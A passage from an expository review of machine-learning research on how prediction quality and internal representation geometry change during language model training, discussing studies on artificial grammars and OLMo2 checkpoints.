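| Match up to a rotation (*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*) | Predicting one view from another, with matching pairs | The best solution to the training problem | Representations coincide |

Neither the belief-state theory nor the world-model theorem includes a limit on computing power. This is a serious gap, because work on epiplexity suggests that the most useful structure to learn can change with the available computing power.

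### Bits and geometry during training

Tracking prediction and representation as a network learns is the most direct way to test whether they go together. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) took this approach with two artificial languages in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*. They measured bits in one language and geometry in the other, using different networks, so their comparison is less direct than measuring both in the same network.

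The language used to measure bits has 60 words, ten in each of six categories (A, B, C, D, E and U). A sentence has one word from each of A to E, in that order, plus a U word at the beginning or the end. A model that has learned nothing gives each of the 60 words the same probability, so encoding a sentence takes 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly but hasn't memorized any particular sentence needs 1 bit for the position of the U word and log₂ 10 bits for each of the six words, or 20.93 bits.

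For all three sizes of transformer, the code lengths of training sentences and new sentences at first fell together towards 20.93 bits. In the smallest transformer, both stayed near that level. In the two larger ones, the code lengths of training sentences later fell below it while those of new sentences rose, most of all in the largest.

Memorisation could improve predictions of the training sentences only slightly here. There are 2 million grammatical sentences, and half of them were in the training data. A model that had memorised exactly which half would need log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.93 bits for a training sentence, 1 bit less than a model that had learned only the grammar. There is no limit to how many more bits it could need for a new sentence.

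The differences between the networks fit a rough estimate of how much each could store. The training data contained 50,000 of the 100,000 possible sequences from A to E, and remembering which ones takes about 100,000 bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the smallest network could store about 7,000 bits, the middle one about 100,000 and the largest about 700,000. The largest network learned the grammar first even though it had plenty of room to store the sequences separately. This doesn't fit Morris and colleagues' suggestion that models begin to generalise once they run out of such room. The network may have learned the grammar first because the grammar was so regular, and real text might be different.

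In the language used to measure geometry, words from category M always come before words from N, and words from P before words from Q. Wang and colleagues averaged a network's input vectors for the M words and for the P words, and drew a line between the two averages. They then fed in points along the line as artificial words. Early in training, points near the M end made the network predict N words, points near the P end made it predict Q words, and the predictions changed smoothly in between. The networks had therefore organised regions of the space that contained no actual words.

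In the largest of these networks, this pattern was in place after 300 training steps, had weakened by step 76,000 and later broke down, when even the exact centre of the M words no longer led the network to predict N words. After real M words in combinations it hadn't seen, the network still predicted the right category well above chance, though less reliably than before. The geometry and the predictions improved together and later declined together, but the geometry declined much further. Measuring only how well the network predicted categories would have missed most of the change.

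In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) studied saved versions of OLMo2, an openly available language model, from different points in its training. For each version, they estimated how much information the internal states carried about the preceding text and how much about the text that follows. The information bottleneck theory, whose ideal network keeps only what the task needs, predicts two phases of training, in which networks first gain information about the output and then lose irrelevant information about the input.

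The versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters followed this pattern. The second phase began at about the time the loss was levelling off, so the internal states kept changing while predictions improved only slowly. The version with 1 billion parameters completed the first phase but then moved away from the theoretical ideal. As in the artificial languages, the loss and the representation changed together at first and separately later, but here the later change brought the larger models closer to the ideal.

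"Forgetting" is probably the wrong word for that change, because the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the input remains recoverable in principle throughout training. Conklin and colleagues' method compares each state with 100 random directions and blurs the result, so the drop was in how well the blurred states distinguished one input from another. Their measure therefore describes geometry more than it counts lost bits. Their "ideal" is also a simplified limit, in which every bit about the input provides a bit about the output, and they note that the true limit can be less demanding.

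They then compared 47 finished models from several developers. Models closer to the ideal tended to do better across six benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.52. The amount of information about the following text, by itself, had almost no correlation with the scores (0.08). Closeness to the ideal didn't predict how well models followed instructions, and its correlation with the benchmark scores accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the rankings. Better training data could also improve both the representation and the scores without either causing the other.

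Most of the openly available models ended up close to the same point on the researchers' plot of the two kinds of information. This adds only weak evidence of convergence, because two averages reveal very little about how a network is organised. Networks as different as the two that draw the skull could, in principle, have the same pair of values.
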